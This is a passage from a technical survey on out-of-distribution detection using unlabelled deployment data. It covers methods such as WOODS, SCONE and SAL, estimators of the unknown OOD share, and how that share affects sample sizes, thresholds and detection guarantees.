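The Neyman–Pearson rule needs only this ranking and a cutoff set from ID data. For the two bell curves 2 apart and a 5% cap, the wild-to-ID ratio at the threshold is 1.26 if 10% of inputs are OOD and 1.03 if 1% are, but the detector flags the same inputs in both cases. Under the cap, the best test for telling ID from wild data is therefore also the best test for telling ID from pure OOD data. A designer can train a classifier with the ID sample as one class and the wild sample as the other, even if most of the wild sample is ID.

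The argument also works without densities. A detector accepts a fraction

A = (1 − π)·(1 − R_in) + π·R_out

of the wild data. Among detectors that reject exactly the permitted fraction of ID inputs, the first term is the same, so the one that accepts the fewest wild inputs also has the lowest OOD miss rate. Theorem 1 of Blanchard and colleagues proves this for any class of detectors in which a best detector uses the whole cap, as is usual for continuous scores with an adjustable threshold.

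A detector trained only on ID data cannot learn where OOD inputs occur. The standard approach is to flag inputs where the ID density is low, which is optimal if OOD inputs are spread evenly over the region where ID inputs occur. In the three-class example of Franc and colleagues, the OOD inputs cluster at the centre of a common class, so a density-based detector would flag them last. In unlabelled deployment data, the same cluster appears as an excess of inputs around that point. Blanchard and colleagues note that unlabelled data bring at best slight theoretical gains in ordinary two-class problems. In novelty detection, however, they allow a learner to approach the best detector whatever the OOD distribution.

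The result concerns the miss rate at a fixed ID rejection rate. The lowest-risk threshold still depends on π.

### What a small share costs

The unknown share no longer biases the learner's target, but it determines how much data the learner needs. Suppose two detectors each reject 5% of ID inputs, but one misses 36% of OOD inputs and the other 20%. At an OOD share of 10%, they accept 89.1% and 87.5% of the wild data, a difference of 1.6 percentage points. At a share of 1%, the difference is only 0.16 points, which sampling noise can easily hide.

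The second half of Theorem 1 makes this precise. If a detector's acceptance rate on wild data is within L of the lowest achievable, and its ID rejection rate exceeds the cap by at most ε, then its OOD miss rate is above the lowest achievable by at most

[L + (1 − π)·ε]/π

Exceeding the cap by 0.1 percentage points raises this bound by 0.9 percentage points when the OOD share is 10% and by 9.9 when it is 1%.

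For detector classes with a finite VC dimension, L and ε shrink as one over the square root of the sample sizes, ignoring logarithmic factors. If π falls from 0.1 to 0.01, both must become ten times smaller to keep the bound unchanged, which takes about 100 times as many ID inputs and 100 times as many wild inputs. A wild sample of 10,000 would have to grow to a million, and the number of OOD inputs in it would rise from about 1,000 to about 10,000. More OOD inputs are needed because they make up a smaller share of the sample.

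This is a worst-case bound, and a particular problem can require less data. One example is the bell-curve detector that misses 36% of OOD inputs. If its ID rejection rate is known exactly, 10,000 wild inputs give its estimated miss rate a standard error of 3.1 percentage points at an OOD share of 10% and 23 points at a share of 1%. At the 1% share, reducing the standard error to 3.1 points takes about 540,000 wild inputs, 54 times as many. If the detector never flagged an ID input, about ten times as many would be enough to offset the same drop in share.

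The fraction of accepted inputs that are OOD is much easier to control than the miss rate. When the OOD share π is 1%, raising the miss rate from 36% to 56% increases this fraction only from 0.4% to 0.6%. Blanchard and colleagues accordingly bound the error in this fraction without the factor 1/π.

### WOODS

Katz-Samuels and colleagues turned the argument into a training method for neural networks, called WOODS, which learns to classify and detect at the same time. It minimises the fraction of wild inputs that the detector accepts, subject to two constraints:

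- The detector flags at most 5% of ID inputs.
- The classification loss on ID inputs stays below a limit, which the experiments set at twice the loss of the existing classifier.

Neither the objective nor the constraints contain π.

Counts of mistakes have no useful gradient, so WOODS replaces them with smooth losses. Its detection score is the energy

E(x) = −ln Σ exp(f_j(x))

where f_j(x) is the classifier's output for class j. The energy is low when at least one class has a high output, and the detector flags inputs with positive energy. A sigmoid function of the energy, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1, replaces the count. The sigmoid losses for accepting and flagging an input always add up to 1, so the formula for A still holds when these losses replace the error rates.

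The training loop uses the augmented Lagrangian method, which converts constraints into penalties that adjust during training:

1. Start from the classifier already in use. At each step, draw 128 labelled ID inputs and 128 wild inputs.
2. Compute the average loss for accepting wild inputs and add a penalty for each constraint. If the loss exceeds its limit by u, the penalty is λu + βu²/2. It becomes constant once the constraint has enough slack.
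3. Update the network by gradient descent.
4. At the end of each epoch, raise λ for a constraint that the network violates and lower it for one with slack.
5. If the violation is larger than 0.05, also multiply β by a fixed factor, such as 1.1 or 1.5.

WOODS adjusts its penalties until the network meets the cap, whereas Outlier Exposure uses a fixed outlier weight. However, the tolerance of 0.05 is as large as the cap, and the constraint applies to the smooth loss, so an operator should still set the final threshold from held-out ID scores.

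Proposition 3.1 gives guarantees for two ID classes, n ID inputs and m wild inputs. With high probability, the three smooth losses satisfy

- OOD loss ≤ lowest achievable + c₁·(ε_n + ε_m)/π
- ID flagging loss ≤ cap + c₂·ε_n
- classification loss ≤ limit + c₃·ε_n

where c₁, c₂ and c₃ are constants. Only the first bound depends on π, and it has the same 1/π factor as before. Each ε combines ordinary sampling error with the Rademacher complexity, a measure of how well the available networks can fit random labels. Large networks can fit random labels almost perfectly, in which case ε does not shrink with more data and the bound is of little use. Katz-Samuels and colleagues argue that penalising large weights, learning both tasks together and fine-tuning slowly all limit this flexibility, but they do not prove that these measures are enough.

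### Results with matching wild data

The 2022 experiments used CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 as ID data. Half of each dataset's 50,000 training images were labelled ID data, and the other half supplied the ID part of the wild mixture. The OOD part came from one of five image collections, and the test used other images from the same collection. The default OOD share was 10%, on the assumption that most inputs in practice are ID.

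The table shows CIFAR-100 results averaged over the five collections, with 95% of ID inputs accepted. Mahalanobis, the strongest baseline trained only on ID data, measures how far an input's features are from those typical of each class. WOODS-alt replaces the energy score with a small extra network and uses a different loss.

| Method | Uses wild data | OOD miss rate | Accuracy on ID classes |
|---|---|---|---|
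| Mahalanobis | No | 59.6% | 76.0% |
| Outlier Exposure | Yes | 18.9% | 71.7% |
| WOODS | Yes | 11.5% | 74.8% |
| WOODS-alt | Yes | 7.8% | 75.2% |

WOODS lowered the miss rate by 48.10 percentage points compared with Mahalanobis and by 7.36 points compared with Outlier Exposure. Most of the gain over Mahalanobis comes from having any examples of the test collection, since Outlier Exposure achieved a large part of it with the same wild data.

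Outlier Exposure treats every wild input as an outlier, including the ID ones. If the outlier weight is 0.5 and 10% of the wild inputs are OOD, it ranks inputs as if it had trained on clean outliers with a built-in OOD share of 3.3% instead of 33%. This follows from substituting the wild-to-ID ratio into the formula for its score. The ranking then depends mostly on class confidence.

Katz-Samuels and colleagues tuned their method on images known to be OOD, which an operator with only wild data would not have. Their appendix instead proposes training several models, setting each threshold to accept 95% of held-out ID inputs, and choosing the model that accepts the fewest held-out wild inputs. The ranking argument justifies this choice, though sampling error is again magnified by a factor of 1/π.

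### When future OOD inputs are different

The OOD inputs in last month's wild data may differ from those in next month's. To test the effect of such a shift, Katz-Samuels and colleagues used a collection of 300,000 random images as the OOD part of the wild data and tested on the five other collections. They also varied π. The table shows OOD miss rates for CIFAR-100.

| OOD share in wild data | WOODS, random images | WOODS, five other collections | Outlier Exposure, random images | Outlier Exposure, five other collections |
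|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 62.5% | 59.1% | 75.3% | 75.4% |
| 10% | 55.5% | 54.3% | 72.2% | 73.6% |
| 20% | 49.9% | 50.8% | 65.4% | 64.7% |
| 50% | 45.0% | 47.9% | 53.7% | 53.1% |
| 100% | 45.6% | 46.6% | 44.3% | 45.0% |

At a share of 10%, WOODS missed 54.3% of inputs from the five collections, compared with 11.5% when the wild data contained the same collection as the test. The 54.3% miss rate is only about 5 points better than that of Mahalanobis, which needs no wild data, and at a share of 5% the two methods perform almost equally. The average miss rate rose less for CIFAR-10, from 3.8% to 9.6%, while the best ID-only method missed 17.4%. Wild data seem to help mainly with kinds of OOD input that have already appeared.

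WOODS outperformed Outlier Exposure most when the OOD share was low. At 100%, where the wild data contain no ID inputs to cause confusion, Outlier Exposure was slightly better.

These experiments do not directly test how much wild data a low OOD share requires, because the training code draws a new mixture for every batch. If an epoch is one pass through the 25,000 labelled images, 50 epochs at a share of 5% draw about 62,500 OOD images. A fixed wild sample of 25,000 images at the same share would contain only 1,250 OOD images. An operator with one modest sample of wild data could therefore see a steeper decline at low shares than the one in the table.

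### When ID inputs change too

The density-ratio argument assumes that the ID part of the wild data follows the same distribution as the labelled ID data. If one ID class becomes twice as common after training, its inputs have a wild-to-ID ratio of about 2. At an OOD share of 1%, an OOD input with g = 50 has a ratio of only about 1.5, so the detector learns to score inputs from the ID class as more likely to be OOD than the actual OOD input. The smaller the OOD share π, the less drift is needed to cause this error.

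In *Feed Two Birds with One Scone*, Bai, Canal and colleagues (2023) studied wild data that also contain known classes under changed conditions, such as cars in snow when the training images show them in sunshine. A system should classify these images, but WOODS is trained to flag as many wild inputs as it can, including these. Their method, SCONE, requires most ID inputs to have an energy below a negative margin, not just below zero. Shifted images that resemble ID images then tend to have low energy too, so the detector tends to accept them. With a margin of zero, SCONE is the same as WOODS.

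They tested this on CIFAR-10 with noisy versions of its images as the shifted data and house-number images as 10% of the wild data.

| Shifted images in wild data | WOODS, accuracy on shifted images | SCONE, accuracy on shifted images | WOODS, OOD miss rate | SCONE, OOD miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 76.4% | 76.5% | 1.2% | 1.6% |
| 10% | 73.7% | 78.3% | 1.5% | 10.6% |
| 20% | 65.6% | 80.7% | 2.2% | 10.0% |
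| 50% | 52.8% | 84.7% | 2.1% | 10.9% |
| 90% | 52.8% | 86.2% | 1.8% | 13.7% |

A classifier trained without wild data labels 75.1% of the noisy images correctly, so WOODS greatly reduced accuracy on them when half of the wild data had shifted. SCONE prevented this drop but missed about five times as many OOD inputs as WOODS. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, SCONE raised accuracy on shifted images from 44.5% to 65.3%, but the OOD miss rate also rose, from 10.5% to 27.1%.

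The size of the margin determines the balance between accuracy and the miss rate. With half of the wild data shifted, a margin of −2 gave an accuracy of 58.5% and a miss rate of 3.2%, while −10 gave 84.7% and 10.9%. A margin of −50 did not improve accuracy further but raised the miss rate to 19.2%. The designer therefore no longer needs to know π, but still has to judge how far the known classes may drift.

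### Filtering out likely OOD inputs

Du, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Unlabeled Data Provably Help Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, proposed separating likely OOD inputs from the wild data before training the detector. Their method, SAL (Separate And Learn), works as follows:

1. Train a classifier on labelled ID data and compute the average gradient of its loss. A gradient describes how the network's weights would have to change to reduce the loss.
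2. For each wild input, compute the gradient using the class that the network predicts, and subtract the ID average.
3. Find the direction in which these differences are largest overall, known as the top singular vector. An input's filtering score is the squared length of its difference along this direction.
4. Set a threshold that, for example, 95% of ID inputs stay below. Wild inputs above it become candidate outliers.
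5. Train a binary detector to separate labelled ID inputs from the candidates, while continuing to train the classifier.

The filter doesn't use π, but its accuracy depends on π. Du and colleagues measured the filter's error rates with CIFAR-100 as ID data and texture photographs as OOD data. The fourth column, calculated from those error rates, shows how many of the candidates are actually OOD.

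| OOD share | OOD inputs the filter misses | ID inputs the filter selects | Candidates that are OOD | Final OOD miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 37% | 3.1% | 52% | 5.8% |
| 10% | 30% | 3.7% | 68% | 5.7% |
| 20% | 22% | 4.5% | 81% | 5.7% |
| 50% | 20% | 4.7% | 94% | 5.6% |
| 90% | 26% | 4.8% | 99% | 5.9% |

The final detector's performance drops only slightly, even when almost half of its "outliers" are ID. If the filter had the same error rates at an OOD share of 1% as at 5%, only 17% of the candidates would be OOD. The ranking argument would not guarantee that the detector still works well in that case, because the ID inputs that pass the filter are unusual, not a random sample of ID data.

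The theory is much less favourable to small shares. In the bound on the final detector's excess loss, one term is proportional to (1 − π)/π times the lowest achievable ID classification loss. This term grows 11-fold when π falls from 0.1 to 0.01, and more data do not reduce it. Another term depends on the number of wild inputs m. Even in the favourable case where the filter's main error vanishes, it is proportional to

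1/(π²·√((1 − π)·m))

When π falls from 0.1 to 0.01, keeping this term constant takes about 9,000 times as many wild inputs, compared with about 100 times as many in the WOODS bound. The stable miss rates in the table suggest that the bound is very loose, at least for OOD shares of 5% and above.

The filter's main error vanishes if a measure of the difference between wild and ID gradients exceeds roughly √π plus a term for the ID loss, where π is the OOD share of the wild data. Du and colleagues found that this condition held easily at every share they tested, from 5% upwards. It must fail at some lower share because, for a given classifier, the difference between the average wild and ID gradients is π times the difference between the average OOD and ID gradients, so it shrinks faster than √π as π falls.

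With the default share of 10% and matching wild data, SAL reduced the average miss rate on CIFAR-100 to 1.9%. The paper compares this with 7.8% for WOODS, but that figure is for WOODS-alt; the original WOODS missed 11.5%. Accuracy on ID classes was slightly lower, at 73.7%. With CIFAR-10 as the ID data and CIFAR-100 as the OOD data, SAL missed 24.5%, compared with 38.9% for WOODS. With CIFAR-10 as the ID data and random images as the wild outliers, SAL missed an average of 7.5% of inputs from the five other collections, compared with 9.6% for WOODS.

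Later work keeps the same mixture model. *Medix* (2025) uses robust statistics of the gradients, and *LoD* (2025) deliberately gives wild inputs wrong labels and detects OOD inputs from differences in their loss. Both allow any OOD share above 0, up to 1. *Foundations of Unknown-aware Machine Learning* applies the approach to language models, where the unlabelled mixture consists of truthful and hallucinated answers.

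### When the share is close to zero

If π is zero, the wild data are all ID. A learner that tries to separate them from the ID sample has no real difference to learn, and Blanchard and colleagues confirmed in experiments that its AUROC was near one half. WOODS is partly protected because the energy score detects many OOD inputs without wild data, but WOODS-alt has no such protection because its detection network learns only from differences between the two samples.

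Blanchard and colleagues propose a hybrid method that replaces a small fraction p of the wild sample with artificial points spread evenly over the region where ID inputs can occur. If the wild sample contains no OOD inputs, the learner separates ID data from the artificial points, which amounts to flagging inputs with low ID density. If it contains enough OOD inputs, they influence the learner more than the artificial points do.

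The fraction p is hard to choose. When the OOD share π is above zero, the artificial points add p/[π·(1 − p)] to the bound on the excess miss rate. With p = 1%, this adds about 10 percentage points at π = 10%, but over 100 points at π = 1%, which leaves no guarantee. Reducing p to 0.1% lowers this to about 10 points at π = 1%. But if π is zero, the smaller p makes the bound multiply the learner's estimation errors by 1,000 instead of 100.

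The artificial points need not be uniform. For images, uniformly random pixels look like noise, so a varied collection of auxiliary outliers would probably work better.

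## Estimating the OOD share from unlabelled data

A detector can be trained on wild data without knowing π, the OOD share, if training caps the ID rejection rate. An operator still needs π to set the lowest-risk threshold, to promise that 90% of accepted inputs are ID, or to keep the total number of flags under a limit. Without further assumptions, wild data give only a lower bound on π.

### A lower bound from the flag rate

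The fraction of wild data that a detector accepts is at least (1 − π)·(1 − R_in), the part that comes from ID inputs. Rearranging gives

π ≥ 1 − (fraction of wild data accepted)/(fraction of ID data accepted)

One of the Korean contact-centre assistants mentioned earlier passed 14.2% of requests to a human. Suppose a detector alone made that decision and rejected 5% of held-out ID requests. The OOD share would then be at least 1 − 0.858/0.95, or 9.7%, and higher if the detector missed any OOD requests.

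Other detectors give other bounds, and the highest one comes from accepting only inputs that are scarcest in the wild data relative to the ID data. Even this bound can be too low. Suppose again that an ID input is *a* with probability 0.9 and *b* with probability 0.1, and that 81% of the wild data are *a* and 19% are *b*. Several explanations fit:

| OOD share | OOD inputs that are *a* | OOD inputs that are *b* |
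|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0% | 100% |
| 20% | 45% | 55% |
| 50% | 72% | 28% |
| 100% | 81% | 19% |

Each row produces the same wild data, so a larger sample cannot help to choose between them. Shares below 10% are impossible, because the *a* inputs from the ID data alone would then exceed 81% of the wild data.

Jain, White and colleagues (2016), in *Nonparametric semi-supervised learning of class proportions*, proved that this pattern is general. The ID fraction can take any value above zero up to a maximum, which is the smallest value of p_wild/p_in. Since that ratio equals (1 − π) + π·g(x), the lower bound on the OOD share is

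π·(1 − g_min)

where g_min is the smallest likelihood ratio at any ID input. It is also the largest fraction of the OOD distribution that could be a hidden copy of the ID distribution. In the second row, g_min is 0.45/0.9 = 0.5, so the bound is half the true share.

The bound equals π only if g_min is zero. Blanchard and colleagues called this condition irreducibility, meaning that the OOD distribution is not a mixture that contains the ID distribution. The wild data cannot confirm this condition, since every row of the table fits them equally well. The survey *Text Classification Under Class Distribution Shift* (2025) warns that the share of unknown-class inputs generally cannot be estimated without prior knowledge, which makes thresholds hard to set.

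Irreducibility can hold even when the ID and OOD scores overlap everywhere. It holds for the two bell curves because g(s) = exp(2s − 2) approaches zero at low scores. It fails if the OOD scores have the same mean as the ID scores but twice the standard deviation. The smallest likelihood ratio is then 0.5, and only half of the OOD share can be recovered from the wild data.

The share of OOD inputs can sometimes be estimated even when no detector could pick them out. Suppose a new disease looks exactly like eczema in photographs, and a clinic's known cases are half eczema and half psoriasis. If 60% of new photographs look like eczema and 40% like psoriasis, and the ratio of eczema to psoriasis has not changed, then the known diseases account for 0.4/0.5 = 80% of the new photographs and the new disease accounts for the other 20%.

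### Finding the largest ID component

Blanchard and colleagues proposed an estimator that converges to the true share under irreducibility, but Garg, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Mixture Proportion Estimation and PU Learning*, describe it as computationally infeasible and note that convergence can be arbitrarily slow. Their own method, Best Bin Estimation, reduces each input to one number:

1. Train a classifier to separate ID data from wild data, and use it to score held-out inputs of both kinds. A high score means that an input looks ID.
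2. For each cutoff c, compute q_in(c) and q_wild(c), the fractions of ID and wild inputs that score at least c. These inputs form the "top bin".
3. Add an error margin to the ratio q_wild(c)/q_in(c). With n_in ID inputs and n_wild wild inputs, the margin is [(1 + γ)/q_in(c)]·[√(ln(4/δ)/(2n_wild)) + √(ln(4/δ)/(2n_in))], where δ is the allowed probability of failure and γ a small constant.
4. Choose the cutoff with the lowest total. The ratio at that cutoff estimates the ID fraction, and one minus the ratio estimates π.

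The method works if some top bin contains ID inputs but no OOD inputs. Any OOD inputs in the bin raise the ratio and make the estimated OOD share too low. A stricter cutoff keeps them out but leaves fewer inputs to count. The table shows this trade-off for the bell curves 2 apart, with 10,000 ID and 10,000 wild inputs. Low scores are the ID-like ones here, so the bin contains all scores below the stated value.

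| Bin | ID inputs in bin | Average estimate, true share 10% | Standard error | Average estimate, true share 1% | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | 84% | 8.1% | 0.6 points | 0.8% | 0.6 points |
| Below 0 | 50% | 9.5% | 1.3 points | 0.95% | 1.4 points |
| Below −1 | 16% | 9.9% | 3.0 points | 0.99% | 3.2 points |

The standard error hardly depends on the share, so an error that is tolerable when the share is 10% can be larger than the share itself when it is 1%. With the middle bin, reducing the standard error to 0.25 percentage points at a share of 1% would take about 320,000 inputs of each kind.

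Storey's estimate of the ID fraction, used earlier with p-values, is nearly the same ratio with a fixed bin that contains half of the ID inputs. *A Flexible Procedure for Mixture Proportion Estimation in Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (Lin, 2018) uses this connection by training a classifier on ID and wild data and then applying estimators from multiple testing to the classifier's outputs.

AlphaMax, a method by Jain and colleagues, uses the likelihood to estimate the same maximum ID fraction. As the assumed ID fraction rises to that maximum, the likelihood stays flat because some OOD distribution still lets the mixture fit the wild data perfectly. Beyond the maximum, the likelihood falls. In the two-point example, the bend is at an ID fraction of 0.9. With 1,000 wild inputs, the log-likelihood is about 7.6 below its flat level at a fraction of 0.95 but only 0.3 below it at 0.91, so the bend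 is hard to locate exactly.

As training continues, a large neural network can memorise the ID inputs in the wild sample and score them as wild, which makes the estimate from the top bin unreliable. Garg and colleagues' method, (TED)ⁿ, therefore repeats the estimate throughout training. Before each epoch, it estimates the ID fraction, discards that fraction of the wild training inputs, starting with the most ID-like, and then trains on the rest.

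They tested the estimators on mixtures in which half of the wild inputs came from the unseen class or classes. The table gives the average absolute error in percentage points. DEDPUL is an earlier method that also uses the outputs of an ID-versus-wild classifier.

| Task and network | (TED)ⁿ | Best Bin Estimation | DEDPUL | AlphaMax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, five classes against five, ResNet | 2.6 | 9.1 | 9.1 | 12.5 |
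| The same, simple fully connected network | 22.5 | 17.7 | 13.8 | 30 |
| Cats against dogs, ResNet | 7.8 | 17.6 | 17.0 | 17 |
| Handwritten digits, 0–4 against 5–9 | 2.4 | 3.2 | 3.1 | 9.0 |
| Film reviews, positive against negative | 0.8 | 1.1 | 1.6 | 7 |

The comparison favours the last three methods because Garg and colleagues used true labels, which an operator does not have, to decide when to stop training their classifiers. The choice of network mattered at least as much as the choice of estimator.

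These results provide little evidence about how well the methods work when OOD inputs are rare. Garg and colleagues varied the mixture but left out high ID fractions for CIFAR-10 and the film reviews because every method gave trivial estimates there. An error of 2.6 percentage points would be acceptable for the chatbots, with OOD shares of 42% to 72%, but not for the skin photographs, with a share of 1.3%. Best Bin Estimation is still used, for example in *Positive-Unlabeled Preference Optimization For Chest X-ray Report Generation* (2026).

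### Expectation-maximisation with an assumed OOD distribution

If the designer already has an estimate of the likelihood ratio g, for example from a network trained with auxiliary outliers, there is a simpler method. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker published it in 2002 for classifiers whose class frequencies change after training. Applied to the OOD share, it works as follows:

1. Start with any guess for π between 0 and 1.
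2. For each wild input, compute the probability that it is OOD, π·g(x)/[(1 − π) + π·g(x)].
3. Replace π with the average of these probabilities, and repeat until it stops changing.

No round lowers the likelihood of the wild data. In the two-point example, suppose the designer assumes that OOD inputs are always *b*, so g is 0 for *a* and 10 for *b*. From a starting estimate of 50%, successive rounds give 17.3%, 12.8%, 11.3% and 10.7%, and the estimates converge to 10%.

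The estimate depends on the assumed OOD distribution. If the auxiliary outliers were half *a* and half *b*, the same wild data would give an estimate of 22.5%. Both assumptions fit the data perfectly, so a good fit does not show that the outliers resemble the real OOD inputs. DEDPUL uses similar updates but estimates the ratios from the ID and wild data, so it needs no auxiliary outliers. According to Garg and colleagues, its author concedes that it often fails and returns an ID fraction of zero, and then has to use another estimator.

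Even a correct likelihood ratio has limited power when OOD inputs are rare. Gaucher, Blanchard and Chazal (2024), in *Supervised Contamination Detection, with Flow Cytometry Application*, study tests for whether a sample contains any cells of a rare type. If both distributions are known and overlap everywhere, the smallest detectable share is about

2.5/√(n·σ²)

for a test with a 5% false-alarm probability and 80% power. Here σ² is the average of (g − 1)² over ID data. For bell curves 1 apart and 10,000 inputs, that is 1.9%.

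The limit is much lower if some OOD inputs fall where ID inputs never do, because a single input there proves that the data contain OOD inputs. If half of all OOD inputs fall in such a region, an OOD share of 0.06% is enough for a 95% chance of seeing at least one there among 10,000 inputs. Estimating the share with Best Bin Estimation instead requires a region that contains only ID inputs.

### Correcting a ratio learned from wild data

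Narasimhan and colleagues estimate the share as one step in building their combined rule for detection and classification. They limit the total fraction of inputs flagged, not the ID rejection rate, so the argument by which π drops out of WOODS does not apply. In their notation π is the ID fraction, but the steps below keep π for the OOD share:

1. Train a classifier on labelled ID data together with a binary output s(x) that separates ID data from wild data. The two groups have equal total weight, so exp(−s(x)) estimates the ratio p_wild(x)/p_in(x).
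2. Collect a set of "strictly inlier" examples, which the OOD distribution could never produce. The ratio is 1 − π for each of them, so its average over the set gives an estimate of π.
3. Recover the likelihood ratio at every input as g(x) = [exp(−s(x)) − (1 − π)]/π.
4. Insert g(x) and the classifier's probabilities into the combined rule.

At an input where the wild-to-ID ratio is 1.4, an estimated OOD share of 10% gives g = (1.4 − 0.9)/0.1 = 5. An estimate of 5% gives g = 9, and an estimate of 20% gives g = 3.

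The second step is the weak point. Narasimhan and colleagues say that a random subset of ID data can serve as the strictly inlier set, and in their experiments they hold out 5% of the ID test images for this purpose. But the average of p_wild/p_in over ordinary ID data is

∫ p_in(x)·[p_wild(x)/p_in(x)] dx = ∫ p_wild(x) dx

taken over the region where ID inputs can occur. If OOD inputs never fall outside that region, the integral is 1 whatever the mixture. The estimated OOD share is then zero, and the third step divides by zero. More generally, if a fraction v of OOD inputs falls inside the region, the method estimates π·(1 − v). It gives the right answer for ordinary ID samples only if ID and OOD data do not overlap.

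Averaging the ratio only over ID inputs in a well-chosen region solves much of the problem. The average is then the fraction of wild data that falls in that region divided by the fraction of ID data that does, which is the ratio in Best Bin Estimation. For the bell curves with a share of 10%, averaging over all ID inputs gives an estimate of 0%, while averaging over those with scores below 0 gives 9.5%.

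The experiments used CIFAR-100 as ID data and the two wild mixtures mentioned earlier. One mixture was 90% OOD, with images from a different collection than the test images, and the other was 10% OOD, with images from the same collection as the test images. The table gives the area under the risk-coverage curve (lower is better) for the method trained on wild data and for the better of two versions that use only ID data.

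| Test collection | ID data only, 90% setting | Wild data, 90% setting | ID data only, 10% setting | Wild data, 10% setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 0.204 | 0.289 | 0.196 | 0.221 |
| Places | 0.286 | 0.305 | 0.210 | 0.199 |
| LSUN | 0.226 | 0.243 | 0.226 | 0.209 |
| LSUN, resized | 0.294 | 0.187 | 0.223 | 0.215 |
| Textures | 0.241 | 0.249 | 0.318 | 0.218 |

In the 10% setting, the method also beat all three competitors trained on the same wild data in each of seven test collections. The gain may not come from the estimate of π, because the competitors lack both a correction for the ID inputs in the wild data and the combined rule. Narasimhan and colleagues do not report how accurate the estimate was.

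In an appendix, they kept the wild data at 90% OOD and changed the test mixture to 25% or 75% OOD. The best method was the same at all three test shares for four of the five collections. For the fifth, textures, the top two methods differed by only 0.002 when their order changed. The areas rose with the OOD share, as they would even for a perfect detector. For house numbers, the wild-trained method's area was 0.160 at 25% and 0.468 at 75%. Because the area averages over every flag rate, the test does not show whether a threshold based on an estimate of 90% would suit a stream in which 25% of inputs are OOD.

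### What a twofold error costs

The effect of an error in π depends on how the operator uses the estimate. For the bell curves with centres 2 apart, a twofold error when π is small moves the lowest-risk threshold by only about 0.35, if the operator knows g.

An operator who instead learns the ratio of wild to ID data from the same stream is better protected. Subtracting the ID part from p_wild turns the lowest-risk rule into

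flag x when p_wild(x)/p_in(x) > 2·(1 − π)

and the right-hand side hardly changes when π is small. Doubling an estimate from 1% to 2% lowers it from 1.98 to 1.96, whereas the cutoff on g falls from 99 to 49. The next table compares the two approaches when the true share is 10%.

| Share the operator uses | Threshold with g known | Risk | Threshold with wild-to-ID ratio known | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
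| 5% | 2.47 | 7.4% | 2.15 | 7.0% |
| 10% | 2.10 | 7.0% | 2.10 | 7.0% |
| 20% | 1.69 | 7.9% | 1.97 | 7.1% |

The wild-to-ID ratio already reflects how common OOD inputs are, so the operator needs π only for a small adjustment. Errors in the learned ratio probably matter more than errors in π.

This protection disappears when misses and false alarms are not equally bad. If a miss is c times as bad as a false alarm, the cutoff on the wild-to-ID ratio becomes (1 − π)·(1 + 1/c). For c = 9 and a true share of 10%, the cutoff is 1.0. An operator who assumes 20% uses 0.89 instead, and because the ratio is never below 0.9, the detector flags everything. Assuming 5% only raises the threshold on the score from 1 to 1.22. As c grows, the cutoff approaches 1 − π, and the operator has to know the share more accurately.

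### A guaranteed detection rate

Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues (2018), in *Open Category Detection with PAC Guarantees*, use the share to guarantee that a detector catches a chosen fraction of OOD inputs, such as 95%. Their method needs clean ID data, wild data and any score that tends to be higher for OOD inputs:

1. For each possible threshold t, compute F_in(t) and F_wild(t), the fractions of ID and wild inputs that score at most t.
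2. Subtract the ID part to estimate the same fraction for OOD inputs, F_out(t) = [F_wild(t) − (1 − π)·F_in(t)]/π.
3. Use the largest threshold at which this estimate is no more than q, the acceptable miss rate.

The division by π magnifies sampling errors. To keep the miss rate below q + ε with probability 1 − δ, Theorem 1 asks for more than

½·ln[2/(1 − √(1 − δ))]·(1/ε)²·[(2 − π)/π]²

The method uses equal numbers of ID and wild inputs. With q, ε and δ all at 5%, it guarantees a detection rate of 90% and requires about 7,900 inputs of each kind at an OOD share of 50%, 315,000 at 10% and 35 million at 1%.

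In a simulation with nine-dimensional data, the detector needed far fewer inputs than the theorem requires. With 10,000 inputs of each kind and an OOD share of 1%, it caught 93.2% of OOD inputs on average, below the target of 98%. The theorem would require 6.4 million inputs to guarantee the detection rate that 95 of the 100 runs achieved. With only 100 inputs of each kind, the average was 71%.

The guarantee also holds if the operator uses an upper bound on π instead of the exact value, provided that wild inputs tend to score at least as high as ID inputs. But a loose bound causes more false alarms on ID inputs. The table shows this effect for the bell curves with unlimited data, a true share of 10% and a target detection rate of 95%.

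| Share the operator uses | Threshold | OOD inputs caught | ID inputs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.04 | 49% | 2% |
| 9% | 0.85 | 87% | 20% |
| 10% | 0.36 | 95% | 36% |
| 11% | −0.21 | 98.7% | 58% |
| 20% | −1.28 | 99.95% | 90% |

A better score would not help much, because when the operator uses 11%, the second step assumes that one in eleven OOD inputs looks exactly like ID data. To catch 95% of the assumed OOD group as a whole, even a score that separates the real groups perfectly must flag 45% of ID inputs. Liu and colleagues saw the same effect on six datasets with OOD shares of 10%, 20% and 40%. Overestimating the share by 0.2 to 1 percentage points raised the detection rate by 1 to 5 points and the false-alarm rate by 1 to 34 points.

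The guarantee thus needs a tight upper bound on π, but wild data alone provide only a lower bound. Liu and colleagues believe that a method for estimating such an upper bound is possible but had not found one with a guarantee. They suggest using domain knowledge, earlier data or inspection of a sample. If a person labels 1,000 random inputs and finds 100 OOD, the 95% upper confidence limit on π is about 11.7%. If the true share is 10%, a threshold based on that limit would flag about two-thirds of ID inputs, even with a score that separates ID from OOD perfectly. It would be better to set the threshold directly from the scores of the 100 OOD inputs. Setting it at the second-lowest score guarantees a detection rate of at least 95% with 96% confidence, without requiring an estimate of π.

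### When the share or the known classes change

Liu and colleagues' threshold depends only on how OOD inputs score, so it stays valid if the OOD share later changes, as long as the mix of OOD sources stays the same. They point out that an operator could raise the share of OOD inputs in the wild sample to make the threshold easier to estimate.

An operator who wants the lowest-risk threshold has to re-estimate the share as it drifts, for example from the most recent week of inputs. A longer window makes the estimate less noisy but more outdated. For the bell curves, with a share near 10%, 1,000 inputs a day, a very large ID sample and the bin of scores below 0, the standard error is 3.1 percentage points for one day of data, 1.2 for a week and 0.6 for 30 days. If the share rises by 0.2 points a day, the weekly estimate lags by 0.6 points and the 30-day estimate by 2.9. The weekly window is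 the best of the three at this rate of drift, but the 30-day window would be best if the share were stable.

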